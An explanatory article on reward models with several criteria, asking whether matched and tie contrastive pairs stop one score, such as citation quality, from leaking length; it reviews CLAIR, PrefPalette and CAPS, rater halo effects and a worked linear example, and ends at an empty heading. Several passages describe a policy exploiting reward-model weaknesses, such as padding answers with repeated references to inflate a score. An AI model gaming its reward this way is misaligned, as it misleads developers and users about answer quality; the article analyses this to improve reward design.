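# Can contrastive pairs make the criteria in a reward model separable?

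## Reward models, criteria and what it means for them to be separable

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers use these numbers to train language models and to choose between candidate answers. One overall number is often too coarse, so some reward models return several, such as one for factual accuracy, one for relevance and one for brevity. Each quality that gets its own score is a criterion. Separate scores are only useful if they measure separate things. One way to encourage this is to train the reward model on contrastive pairs (two answers to the same prompt, one labelled "better") whose answers differ in one criterion and as little else as possible.

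Suppose a developer wants to score citation quality, meaning how well an answer's sources support its claims. They gather pairs of answers to research questions and pay people to mark the better-cited answer in each pair. The labels are accurate, but the better-cited answers are also longer, because a writer with more sources has more to report. A reward model could therefore agree with nearly every label by learning to recognise either good citations or long answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this problem attribution ambiguity. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, they start from almost the same case, in which the winning answer cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and runs longer.

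*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by language models with web search. Longer answers tended to win (a regression coefficient of 0.334), and so did answers with more citations (0.209). For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (0.285), but irrelevant citations were associated with them almost as strongly (0.273). The researchers don't claim that a citation causes a vote, but a reward model fits correlations like these whether or not they are causal.

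Expert judges behave differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two sets of comparisons of answers to scientific questions, one with 12,249 comparisons and one with 169. In both, researchers preferred answers with more diverse citations but fewer of them overall. Length had no significant effect in the large set, but in the small one, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points. Two of the four language models that judged the same answers, Gemma and Qwen, favoured longer ones in both sets. The relationship between length and preference therefore depends on who the judges are and which answers they compare, so a developer can't assume its size in advance. Length is a spurious attribute where it correlates with preference without making an answer better.

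### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models rest on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and it makes the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depend on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

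Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)) over the pairs.

This formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change no predicted preference, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, includes a proof that the shift can vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself. Any contribution that is the same for both answers in a pair cancels out, and matched pairs rely on this.

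The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B). Usually, a final linear layer, called the head, then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if one holds the lists fixed, training the head is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' lists.

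In the citation example, suppose the network represents an answer with just two numbers, citation quality q and length l, and in every training pair the better answer has one unit more of each. A head that computes q, one that computes l, and one that computes (q + l)/2 all give a gap of 1 on every pair, so all three assign every label a probability of 0.73 and have the same loss. Ten times as many pairs of the same kind would still give them equal losses. In real data, a few well-cited answers will be short, and only the pairs containing those answers provide evidence about which head is right.

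A reward model can have several heads on one shared network, each scoring its own criterion. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for inspecting reward models, lists designs of both kinds: Skywork-Reward has a single head, while ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward produce several scores. Developers can also train a separate network for each criterion, as in fine-grained RLHF. To get one number out of several, they commonly take a weighted sum:

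R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ,

where each s is the score for one criterion and each w is a weight that the developer sets.

### Using the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model, so *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats best-of-n as an inference-time technique rather than training.

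Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model. The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers, receives their rewards, and shifts its probabilities towards answers that scored well. Over many rounds it can arrive at kinds of answer that it almost never wrote at the start. To limit this drift, developers subtract a penalty and maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

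where the reference is normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference: for each answer the policy writes, take the logarithm of how much more likely the answer is now than under the reference, and average. It is zero when nothing has changed. The constant β sets the price of moving. Liu, Shi and Sun give the reason for the penalty: a policy that is free to drift may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

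The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(R/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is 0.2 higher than another's gains a factor of about 7.4 in relative likelihood, so small errors in a score can have large effects on what a policy writes. Optimisation pressure is how hard a developer selects or trains for high reward, and people often measure it by the KL divergence from the starting point. Too much of it can make answers worse while the reward still rises, which is known as reward over-optimisation.

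### Matched pairs and tie pairs

A matched pair is a contrastive pair whose answers are meant to differ in one criterion and agree in all others. For example, two answers to the prompt "When did the Aral Sea begin to shrink?" might both read "It began to shrink in the 1960s, after Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed it." One cites a hydrological survey that documents the change, and the other cites a travel blog that never mentions it. The label marks the survey version as better on citation quality. Because the answers are the same length, a head that relied only on length would predict a probability of 0.5 that the survey version is better, and would incur a loss for failing to match the label.

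In a tie pair, by contrast, both answers cite the survey for the same claim, but one takes 20 words and the other takes 80, with a paragraph of scene-setting that adds nothing. The label marks them as equal on citation quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a tie corresponds to a probability of 0.5, which requires equal scores, so training pushes the citation head to ignore the extra 60 words. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) combines the two types of pair. A language model raises or lowers one quality of an answer at a time, and added pairs with tie labels train the reward model to disregard qualities that should not affect the score.

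### Three meanings of "separable"

Saying that a reward model's criteria are separable can mean one of three things, which differ considerably in strength.

The weakest form, apparent separability, means that the scores are uncorrelated on some dataset, so a high score on one criterion doesn't predict the score on another. It is easy to check, and a model can be trained for it directly. *ODIN* (2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, gave a reward model one head for quality and one for length, penalised any correlation between the quality score and the number of tokens in the answer, and discarded the length head before reinforcement learning.

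A stronger claim is that each score responds only to changes in its own attribute. The citation score should change when the citations get better or worse, but not when the answer only gets longer. A change caused by length alone is leakage, and a model without leakage can be called separable one attribute at a time. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) distinguish an attribute's correlation with reward from its causal effect. Comparing the average reward of long answers with that of short ones measures a correlation. The causal effect of length is the average difference in reward between two versions of the same answer that differ only in length. They point out that the correlation can be large even when the reward model is completely insensitive to the attribute.

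The strongest claim is that the criteria remain separable on the outputs of a policy trained against the scores, and they are genuinely separable only if this is true.

Criteria can appear separable even when the score for one is affected by another. For example, suppose there are 100 answers, each either long or short and either well or poorly cited. A second criterion, brevity, scores short answers +1 and long ones −1. As in the opening example, the well-cited answers tend to be long.

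| Answers | Number | Citation score that responds only to citations | Citation score with no correlation to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, well cited | 40 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Long, poorly cited | 10 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Short, well cited | 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Short, poorly cited | 40 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

A correlation of zero with another criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for a score to respond only to its own criterion. The score in the last column averages zero among long answers and zero among short ones, so it has no correlation with brevity. But padding a short, well-cited answer without changing its sources lowers its citation score from 1.6 to 0.4, because training added a length penalty that cancels the real correlation between length and good citations. The score that responds only to citations averages 0.6 among long answers and −0.6 among short ones, so it would fail a correlation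 test even though it does exactly what the developer wanted. Decorrelation can still help. The policies from *ODIN* got better ratings at a given length than policies trained on an ordinary reward model.

The step from one-at-a-time separability to genuine separability can also fail. Suppose the developer trains on tie pairs until padding no longer changes the citation score, and confirms this by editing several thousand ordinary answers of 50 to 300 words. The developer then trains a policy against the score, and the policy drifts towards 900-word answers that repeat the same three references under every paragraph. The earlier test was correct for the answers it covered, but it included none like these. Here the citation score rises with every repetition, even though the sources and the claims they support stay the same, so length affects the score again.

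*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a reward relies on a feature such as length by fitting a weighted sum of features to the reward and reading off that feature's weight. The weights depend on the answers used for the fit, so the same reward model can rely heavily on length in a policy's outputs but not at all in an audit dataset. In one of the paper's experiments, subtracting a length penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning of a small Llama model made its answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

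### Why developers want separable criteria

One practical reason to want separable criteria is that developers adjust the weights. Suppose the citation score depends slightly on length, so that it equals q + 0.3l, where q is citation quality and l is length, and the brevity score is −l. With a weight of 1 on citations and 0.5 on brevity, each extra unit of length lowers the total reward by 0.2. If the developer then decides that sourcing matters more and doubles the citation weight, each extra unit raises the reward by 0.1. The policy now has an incentive to write longer answers, even though the brevity weight hasn't changed.

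Leakage also makes problems harder to diagnose. If users complain that a new model pads its answers, the developer will check the scores to find out why. A leaking citation score will have risen with the padding. Because that rise looks like better sourcing, the developer may look for the cause in the wrong place.

If a citation score rewards length as well as citations, a policy will tend to add words, because that is easier than finding a source that supports a claim. Separability removes this shortcut, but a score that responds only to citations can still be wrong about them, for instance by accepting a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. The criteria can also still conflict with each other. A short answer has less room for sources, and when Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) raised the weight on relevance in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*,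 the policy's answers became shorter and less complete.

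## How pairs that differ in one criterion are made and selected

A person can write a matched pair like the two Aral Sea answers in a few minutes, but training a reward model requires thousands of pairs, so developers use language models to produce them. They can have a model edit an existing answer, or they can sample many answers to the same prompt and search for two that differ only in the chosen criterion. Editing gives developers more control over what changes, but sampled answers are more like the ones a policy writes.

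### Editing an answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an editing method called CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). The model to be improved, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the worse half of the pair. A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, then revises that answer, changing as little as it can while making it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision is automatically labelled the better half, so nobody has to judge the pair.

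In one CLAIR example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's answer miscounts the Paris restaurants as two, and the revision corrects this to three. A matched pair needs a small correction like this one, but the revision also adds a percentage and a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. A reward model could learn from the corrected count, the extra words or the livelier ending, because the label is equally consistent with all three. CLAIR isn't designed to prevent this, since its instructions ask for three improvements at once. Its pairs differ less than ordinary pairs do, but still in more than one criterion.

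D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. They trained Llama on each set of pairs and recorded the change in its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. One of their training methods was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, but both answers can become less likely. Their own method, APO-zero, raises the better answer's probability and lowers the worse one's. The table gives the change in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints.

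| How the pair was made | Words and word parts in common | Change with APO-zero | Change with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it (CLAIR) | 43.11% | +7.65 | +0.55 |
| Two answers from Llama, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39.06% | +4.65 | +4.00 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 18.05% | +0.80 | +1.10 |
| Llama's answer and a fresh answer from GPT-4 Turbo | 24.35% | −1.70 | −5.00 |

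The most useful comparison is between the top and bottom rows, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer in both. Llama improved when trained on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's answer, but got worse when GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new one, which suggests that keeping the two answers close matters a great deal. However, CLAIR beat pairs of Llama's own answers only with APO-zero, and did worse than them with DPO on this version of the benchmark. The scores also measure how many questions the policy gets right, not whether a reward model trained on the pairs could tell correctness from engagement.

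Another weakness of CLAIR as a source of matched pairs is that GPT-4 Turbo has edited every better answer and none of the worse ones, so a reward model could get every label right by recognising GPT-4 Turbo's style. Having one model write both answers removes this particular clue. Reber and colleagues deal with the same problem in their tests of reward models by rewriting answers twice.

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict which comments different Reddit communities would vote up. They first trained a small model to recognise each of 19 attributes, including formality, humour, politeness and empathy. For each attribute, they took 100 comments from each of 680 communities and had a large model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite every comment at five levels of that attribute. The five versions of each comment make ten pairs, which gives 680,000 pairs per attribute. They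 labelled the version written at the higher level in each pair as having more of the attribute, and trained the small model on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Li and colleagues also state exactly what a rewrite should preserve. Write s(y) for the content of a comment y, and Aₖ(y) for the amount of attribute k in it. The version of y at level l of attribute a should satisfy

s(new) ≈ s(y), Aₐ(new) ≈ l, and Aₖ(new) ≈ Aₖ(y) for every other attribute k.

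This defines a matched pair in symbols. The method relies on the rewriting model to meet the last condition. Srivastava and colleagues do the same with their edits, which raise or lower one quality at a time.

One set of rewrites in the paper, for supportiveness, illustrates how hard it is to change one attribute and keep the others the same. The original comment is about a joke that describes a real symptom. The least supportive version is a rant, the middle one says flatly that the symptom is common, and the most supportive one warmly thanks the poster for bringing it up. From least to most supportive, the five versions are 57, 36, 18, 24 and 49 words long. Length is not much of a problem here, because the more supportive comment is longer in four of the ten possible pairs and shorter in six. Politeness and empathy are more of a problem, because both seem to rise with supportiveness, although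 both are on the list of attributes that should have stayed the same. A model trained on pairs like these could label them correctly by recognising politeness instead of supportiveness.

The small models chose the right comment in 98.4% to 100% of new pairs, depending on the attribute. That accuracy can't reveal leakage, because Llama 3 405B wrote the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs. If politeness rises with supportiveness in both sets of pairs, a model that detects only politeness will pass the supportiveness test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the learned attributes directly against human annotations.

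### Selecting from a pool of answers

Wang and colleagues' method, Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis (CAPS), instead starts from a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes prompts for which the criterion should matter, ten for each general or legal criterion and two for each medical one. Several models then produce 20 answers to each prompt, with varying amounts of randomness so that the answers differ.

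Next, two judges score every answer from 1 to 10. The criterion-aware judge reads the criterion and scores how well the answer meets it. The blind judge doesn't see the criterion and scores overall quality. For general prompts, its instructions describe quality as relevance, correctness, helpfulness, completeness and coherence. Both judges are DeepSeek-V3.2, called separately with different instructions. Each scores an answer three times, and CAPS keeps the median. An answer satisfies the criterion if its criterion-aware score is above 7 and violates it if the score is below 7. CAPS drops answers that score exactly 7.

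The Empirical Activation Test then asks whether the criterion matters for this prompt. It compares the blind scores of the answers that satisfy the criterion with those of the answers that violate it, using a standard measure called Cohen's d:

d = (average blind score of satisfying answers − average blind score of violating answers) / pooled standard deviation.

For instance, if four satisfying answers have blind scores of 7, 8, 8 and 9 and four violating answers have 6, 7, 7 and 8, the averages differ by 1 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.82, so d is about 1.2. CAPS keeps prompts with d between 0.5 and 2. Below 0.5, meeting the criterion changes the blind judge's scores too little, as when a criterion about citing sources is applied to a request for a poem. Above 2, the difference may be trivial, such as one group of answers being in the wrong language, or it may be an accident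 of coarse scoring. For example, three 7s against three 6s would make d infinite because the scores don't vary within either group.

A prompt can pass this test and still contain many badly matched pairs, so CAPS also examines each pair. Let ΔA be the gap between the two answers' scores from the criterion-aware judge, and ΔB the gap between their scores from the blind judge. The Attribution Ratio is

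AR = ΔA / max(ΔA, ΔB),

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. CAPS requires an AR of at least 0.6. A pair with ΔA = 4 and ΔB = 3 has an AR of 4/4 = 1 and passes. A pair with ΔA = 3 and ΔB = 6 has an AR of 3/6 = 0.5 and fails, since the blind judge sees a much larger difference than the criterion seems to explain. (It would fail anyway, because CAPS also requires ΔB to be between 1 and 5. With ΔA = 2 and ΔB = 4, only the AR would rule a pair out.) The better answer must have a blind score of at least 6, and no answer can appear in more than two pairs. CAPS ranks the remaining pairs by AR × ΔB and keeps at most five for each combination of prompt and criterion.

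The method can find pairs that would be hard to improve by hand. In one from the legal data, a painter runs an unregistered studio, and a gallery wants the painter to repay the studio's debt personally. Both answers correctly conclude that the gallery can demand this. One relies on the article of China's Civil Code that covers such organisations, and the other on a company-law doctrine that applies only to registered companies. The criterion-aware judge scored them 9 and 5, and the blind judge 9 and 7.

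Such pairs are expensive to find. For the medical criteria, Wang and colleagues generated 896,320 answers and made nearly 5.4 million judge calls to get about 2,000 pairs. They estimate that this cost $1,600 to $1,900.

To see which parts of CAPS mattered, the researchers removed them one after another and trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on the resulting pairs. They evaluated the trained models on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions and was scored strictly here, and on PLawBench, which tests practical legal work.

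| Training pairs | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full CAPS | 35.00 | 47.89 |
| Random choice among pairs that pass the AR threshold | 33.00 | 46.95 |
| No AR | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| No AR and no activation test | 28.67 | 46.21 |
| Random pairs from the same pool of answers | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| None (Qwen3-8B before training) | 25.67 | 41.29 |

Using AR added 3.67 points on IFBench and 1.24 on PLawBench. But each result comes from a single training run, and the version without AR or the activation test scored a point below random pairs on IFBench, so small differences may be noise. The large drop that random pairs caused on PLawBench has a simpler explanation: legal answers, as Wang and colleagues point out, often read equally well while relying on different law, so a random label will often mark the wrong answer as better.

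Wang and colleagues list several other limitations. CAPS can't repair a badly written criterion or resolve conflicts between criteria, and difficult reasoning can make AR noisy. The two judges may share biases because they are the same model. The researchers got similar rankings on 50 pairs when they replaced the blind judge with models from three other companies, but they say this does not establish that the judges are independent.

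### Whether the pairs really match

The main weakness of AR is that it compares the sizes of two gaps regardless of their causes. The blind gap is ΔB = c + e, where c comes from the criterion and e from everything else, and AR depends only on the sum. For example, the criterion-aware judge might score two answers 9 and 5 for citations. If the blind judge prefers the better-cited answer by 3 points only because of its citations, then c = 3, e = 0 and AR = 1. If the blind judge prefers the same answer by 3 points only because it is longer, then c = 0 and e = 3, but AR is still 1.

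The activation test doesn't detect this either. If well-cited answers tend to be longer, a blind judge that favors longer answers will score them higher on average, and the prompt will pass because of length rather than citations.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples has this ambiguity. The prompt asks for several ways to say "thank you for your help", and the criterion asks for varied and accurate alternatives. The better answer lists about twice as many phrases as the worse one. The criterion-aware judge scored the two answers 9 and 5, and the blind judge scored them 10 and 9, so AR is 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of the phrases. They may be right, but the list's length could have produced the same scores. In their medical example, the better answer recommends the right drug and the worse one doesn't, but the better answer is also longer, at 85 words to 53.

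The AR threshold also rejects fewer pairs than one might expect, because it matters only when ΔA is 2 or 3. Scores are whole numbers, and the criterion-aware judge must give one answer at least 8 and the other at most 6, so ΔA is at least 2. The blind gap can't exceed 5, so once ΔA reaches 4, AR is at least 4/5, whatever caused the blind gap. This may be why the threshold's exact value made so little difference in the medical data, where moving it from 0.4 to 0.8 changed the trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by no more than 0.2 points.

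The ranking step has a larger effect, but it doesn't isolate the criterion either. AR × ΔB equals ΔA × ΔB divided by the larger gap, which leaves the smaller gap. A pair with gaps of 5 and 5 therefore ranks above one with ΔA = 8 and ΔB = 2, even though the second leaves much less room for other differences. This ranking favours pairs with a clear winner according to both judges. Those pairs may improve training because their labels are more reliable, and the ablation doesn't separate this effect from that of better attribution.

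A more direct check would score both answers on all the other criteria, count their words, and reject the pair if the length or any of those scores differed too much. The criterion-aware judge could already do most of this, but it would take more calls.

Wang and colleagues also criticise CLAIR for poor matching, but they misdescribe the figure they cite. They report a Jaccard similarity of only 43% between its intended and actual differences, which would mean that most of what the editor changed was not what it was supposed to change. The figure, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give as 43.11%, compares the text of the better answer with the text of the worse one. It is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in either. A higher figure means the answers share more wording, and CLAIR's was the highest of the four datasets.

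Even when read correctly, the number is a reason for caution, because two separate answers from Llama to the same prompt share 39.06% of their tokens. A "minimal" revision is therefore only slightly closer to the original than a second attempt would be. Turning one answer in a CLAIR pair into the other takes an average of 1,108 single-character changes, compared with 1,258 for two separate Llama answers. Shared wording is also a poor measure of how well two answers are matched, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, and a paraphrase can replace most of the words without affecting any criterion.

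### Criteria that cannot change alone

Some pairs fail to match because no matching pair exists. Factual accuracy is often easy to isolate, since an editor can replace a correct date with a wrong one of the same length. Completeness is much harder. An answer about why bread fails to rise might explain two causes in 50 words each. A more complete answer that explains four causes equally well needs 200 words instead of 100. The editor can keep it to 100 words, but then each cause gets only 25, and the explanations become thinner. Because

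length = number of points × words per point,

changing the number of points always changes at least one of the other two.

The developer can still choose what changes along with completeness. If the better answer is longer in some pairs and has shorter explanations in others, only completeness favours the better answer in every pair. This is one reason to combine pairs that hold length fixed with pairs that hold content fixed. But no pair differs in completeness alone, so what the model learns depends on the mix of the two kinds.

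Other criteria overlap in meaning. It is hard to imagine a comment becoming much more empathetic without becoming more supportive, so it may be impossible for Llama 3 405B to change only one of the two. A developer could merge the criteria or define one more narrowly, for example by counting only practical offers of help as support.

Raters may not distinguish two criteria even when the criteria are separable in the text. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. After each conversation, participants also rated their favourite first answer on seven attributes. They tended to rate it as more "factual and informative" when it was longer than its rivals (a standardised coefficient of 0.09, with other features of the text held constant). The density of numbers and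 names, which the researchers had chosen as a sign of factual content, had almost no association with this rating (0.01). A developer who asks people which answer is more factual may therefore get labels that partly reflect length, although a longer answer may well be more informative and the data can't show that length caused the ratings.

### Halo effects in the labels

Even a well-matched pair can train a reward model badly if its labels are wrong. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences the ratings of that person's separate qualities. Similarly, a rater impressed by the hydrological survey in the better Aral Sea answer might score it 9 for citations and 8 for relevance, and give the other version 5 and 7. The relevance scores should be the same because the two answers are equally relevant. A relevance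 head trained on these scores would learn to reward good citations, and this leakage would come entirely from the labels.

Edited pairs avoid some of this because the label comes from the instruction to the editor, not from a rater, though the developer has to trust that the editor followed it. Selection depends on judges throughout, so a halo can weaken CAPS's main safeguard. If two answers have a true citation gap of 2 and a blind gap of 4, most of it due to better writing, AR is 0.5 and CAPS rejects the pair. But if the better writing also makes the citations seem better and adds one point to ΔA, AR rises to 0.75 and the pair passes. The more the criterion-aware judge's scores follow its overall impression, the closer ΔA gets to ΔB and the purer the pair appears.

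*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo in twelve language models that scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. The study was pre-registered, meaning that its hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection began. Essays that are good in one respect are often good in others, so a simple correlation between the scores would exaggerate the halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The correlation between the prediction errors then shows whether a judge that scores an essay higher than expected on one competency also tends to do so on the others. The average correlation was 0.264, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

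The figure for trained human raters was lower, averaging 0.148, but they had scored different essays, in English, on different traits. When Sunkavalli had the model judges score the same English essays on the same traits, the median judge had a weaker halo than the human raters. It was 0.19 on one set of essays, where the humans had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the other, where the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. The human figures had risen because Sunkavalli now fitted the statistical model to humans and judges together, so the measure depends on how it is calculated. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether humans or model judges have the stronger halo. There is no good evidence here that replacing human raters with models makes the problem worse or solves it.

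How developers ask for the scores seems to matter. In a follow-up test that was not pre-registered, Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper models to score each competency in a separate call instead of all five at once. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. CAPS already uses separate calls for its two judges, which should help, although some halo remained in Sunkavalli's test even with separate calls.

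Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found a strong common factor in judgements of language models' answers. They used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt, and estimated a single quality score for each answer. This score explained between 72.8% and 85.3% of the mutual information between pairs of verdicts (how much knowing one verdict helps to predict the other). The rest was concentrated among criteria with similar wording.

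The analysis can't tell whether this pattern comes from a halo or from real differences in quality. A model that is good at medical questions will tend to name the right drug, give the right dose and mention the right warning, and an accurate judge will mark all three as correct. Yazdani and colleagues were checking an assumption of their scoring method, which is meant for rubrics whose criteria all reflect one underlying quality. Either way, if verdicts mostly rise and fall together, two answers drawn from a pool will usually differ on several criteria at once. A search for matched pairs then has to find the exceptions, while an editor can try to create them.

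People's ratings contain information about separate attributes. Chen and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to build a profile of each model, showing how factual, creative, safe and so on other participants found it. The attributes were highly correlated in these profiles (0.92 on average), as one would expect if a general impression dominated. The researchers then removed the part common to all seven attributes. Participants who had said that an attribute mattered more to them still gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found especially strong on it (a coefficient of 0.29, with a standard error of 0.08). When the researchers left the common part in but matched people's priorities with the wrong attributes, the average association was close to zero (−0.06, compared with 0.93 for the right ones).

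A halo alone would not produce this pattern, because a general impression doesn't show which attribute a model is best at. But each profile averages many people's impressions over many conversations, while a training pair often has a label from only one rater, so a signal that is clear in the average may be very faint in any single label.

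## What a matched pair can and cannot teach a reward model

Suppose a developer has as many pairs as they need, each edit changes exactly one criterion, and every label is right. A citation head trained on these pairs can still reward length, because the training loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

### What cancels in the loss

Let s₁ be an answer's citation quality and s₂ its length, and suppose the citation head computes

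r = f(s₁) + g(s₂),

where f and g can be any functions. Length leaks into the score unless g is constant. In a matched pair, answers A and B differ in citation quality but have the same length, so

r(A) − r(B) = [f(s₁ of A) + g(s₂)] − [f(s₁ of B) + g(s₂)] = f(s₁ of A) − f(s₁ of B).

The g terms cancel, so the loss is the same whether g is zero, adds 0.3 points per unit of length or subtracts 5. A million pairs constrain g no better than ten do. Matched pairs rule out a head that scores only length, but not one that scores citations and length together.

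When two answers are matched on length, length behaves like a feature of the prompt, such as its topic, because both answers share it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that prompt features cancel out of every comparison if they only add to the reward. They argue that this is rarely the case, since a summary, for example, should be more concise than a story.

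Criteria can interact in the same way, and matched pairs provide evidence about that. If the head computes q + 0.2ql, where q is citation quality and l is length, then improving the citations by one unit raises the score by 1 + 0.2l. Comparing short matched pairs with long ones would reveal the difference. Matched pairs can't reveal any part of the score that depends on length alone.

### A worked example with two features

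In the equation above, f and g are separate functions, but in a network they share weights, so learning f can change g. A small invented example lets us calculate this side effect exactly.

Suppose the network represents each answer with two numbers. One extra unit of citation quality adds a₁ = (1, 0) to them, and one extra unit of length adds a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The two directions overlap, as they might if the network had learned from text in which well-cited answers tended to be long. The head multiplies the two numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so its score rises by w₁ for each unit of citation quality and by 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ for each unit of length. Suppose also that when one answer's citations are one unit better, judges prefer it 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the scores differ by 1.

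Gradient descent moves the weights only along the differences between the answers in the training pairs. Matched pairs that differ in citation quality always differ along a₁, so w₂ never changes. Starting from zero, training ends at w = (1, 0). This head fits the labels as well as any other, but it adds 0.6 to an answer's citation score for each extra unit of length.

A tie pair has equal citation quality but different lengths, so it requires 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0. The matched pairs give w₁ = 1, so w₂ = −0.75, which removes the leakage. The table compares these results with those from other mixes of pairs.

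| Training pairs | Starting weights | Final weights | Effect of one unit of citation quality | Effect of one unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-cited answer is also one unit longer | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Matched pairs | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Matched pairs | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Matched pairs and tie pairs | any | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |
| Better-cited answer is also longer, plus tie pairs | any | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

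When both sets of weights start at zero, matching reduces the weight of length relative to citations from 1 in the first row to 0.6 in the second. How much leakage remains depends on the starting weights and on the angle between a₁ and a₂. If a₂ were (0, 1), training on matched pairs alone would give a head with no leakage, although the loss on those pairs still wouldn't require the leakage to be zero. A penalty on large weights wouldn't solve the problem, because it favours w₂ = 0, the solution that leaks.

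The last row shows something more surprising: with the tie pairs included, it no longer matters that the better-cited answers are longer. In this linear example, the tie pairs separate the two attributes, and the preference pairs only have to make the head respond to citations at all. Srivastava and colleagues train on both kinds of pair and analyse their method with a similar model, in which the difference between two rewards is a weighted sum of differences in attributes and in products of attributes.

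### Which comparisons supply the missing information

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give a general version of this result in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let e be the difference between the trained weights and the true ones, and d the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair. They bound the average of (e · d)² over the training pairs, and the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of pairs.

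An error in a direction that the pairs never vary adds nothing to this average, however large it is. In the example, the weights (1, 0) differ from the ideal (1, −0.75) by e = (0, 0.75). Every matched pair has d = a₁ = (1, 0), so e · d is zero and the guarantee holds despite the leakage. In a tie pair, d = a₂ and e · d is 0.6, which equals the leakage, so adding tie pairs makes the guarantee cover the leakage.

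Zhu and colleagues also consider how to choose which answers to compare next, and their analysis supports choosing pairs whose feature differences the earlier data covered poorly. After thousands of pairs that differ only in citations, that means choosing pairs that differ in something else. They construct a case with four possible answers in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer earns at least 0.1 less expected reward than the best policy, however many comparisons the reward model was trained on.

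Their theory covers training only the head, with the features fixed. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, which can change a₁ and a₂. The terms that depend only on length still cancel, but the side effects become much harder to predict.

### What pairs add to unpaired data

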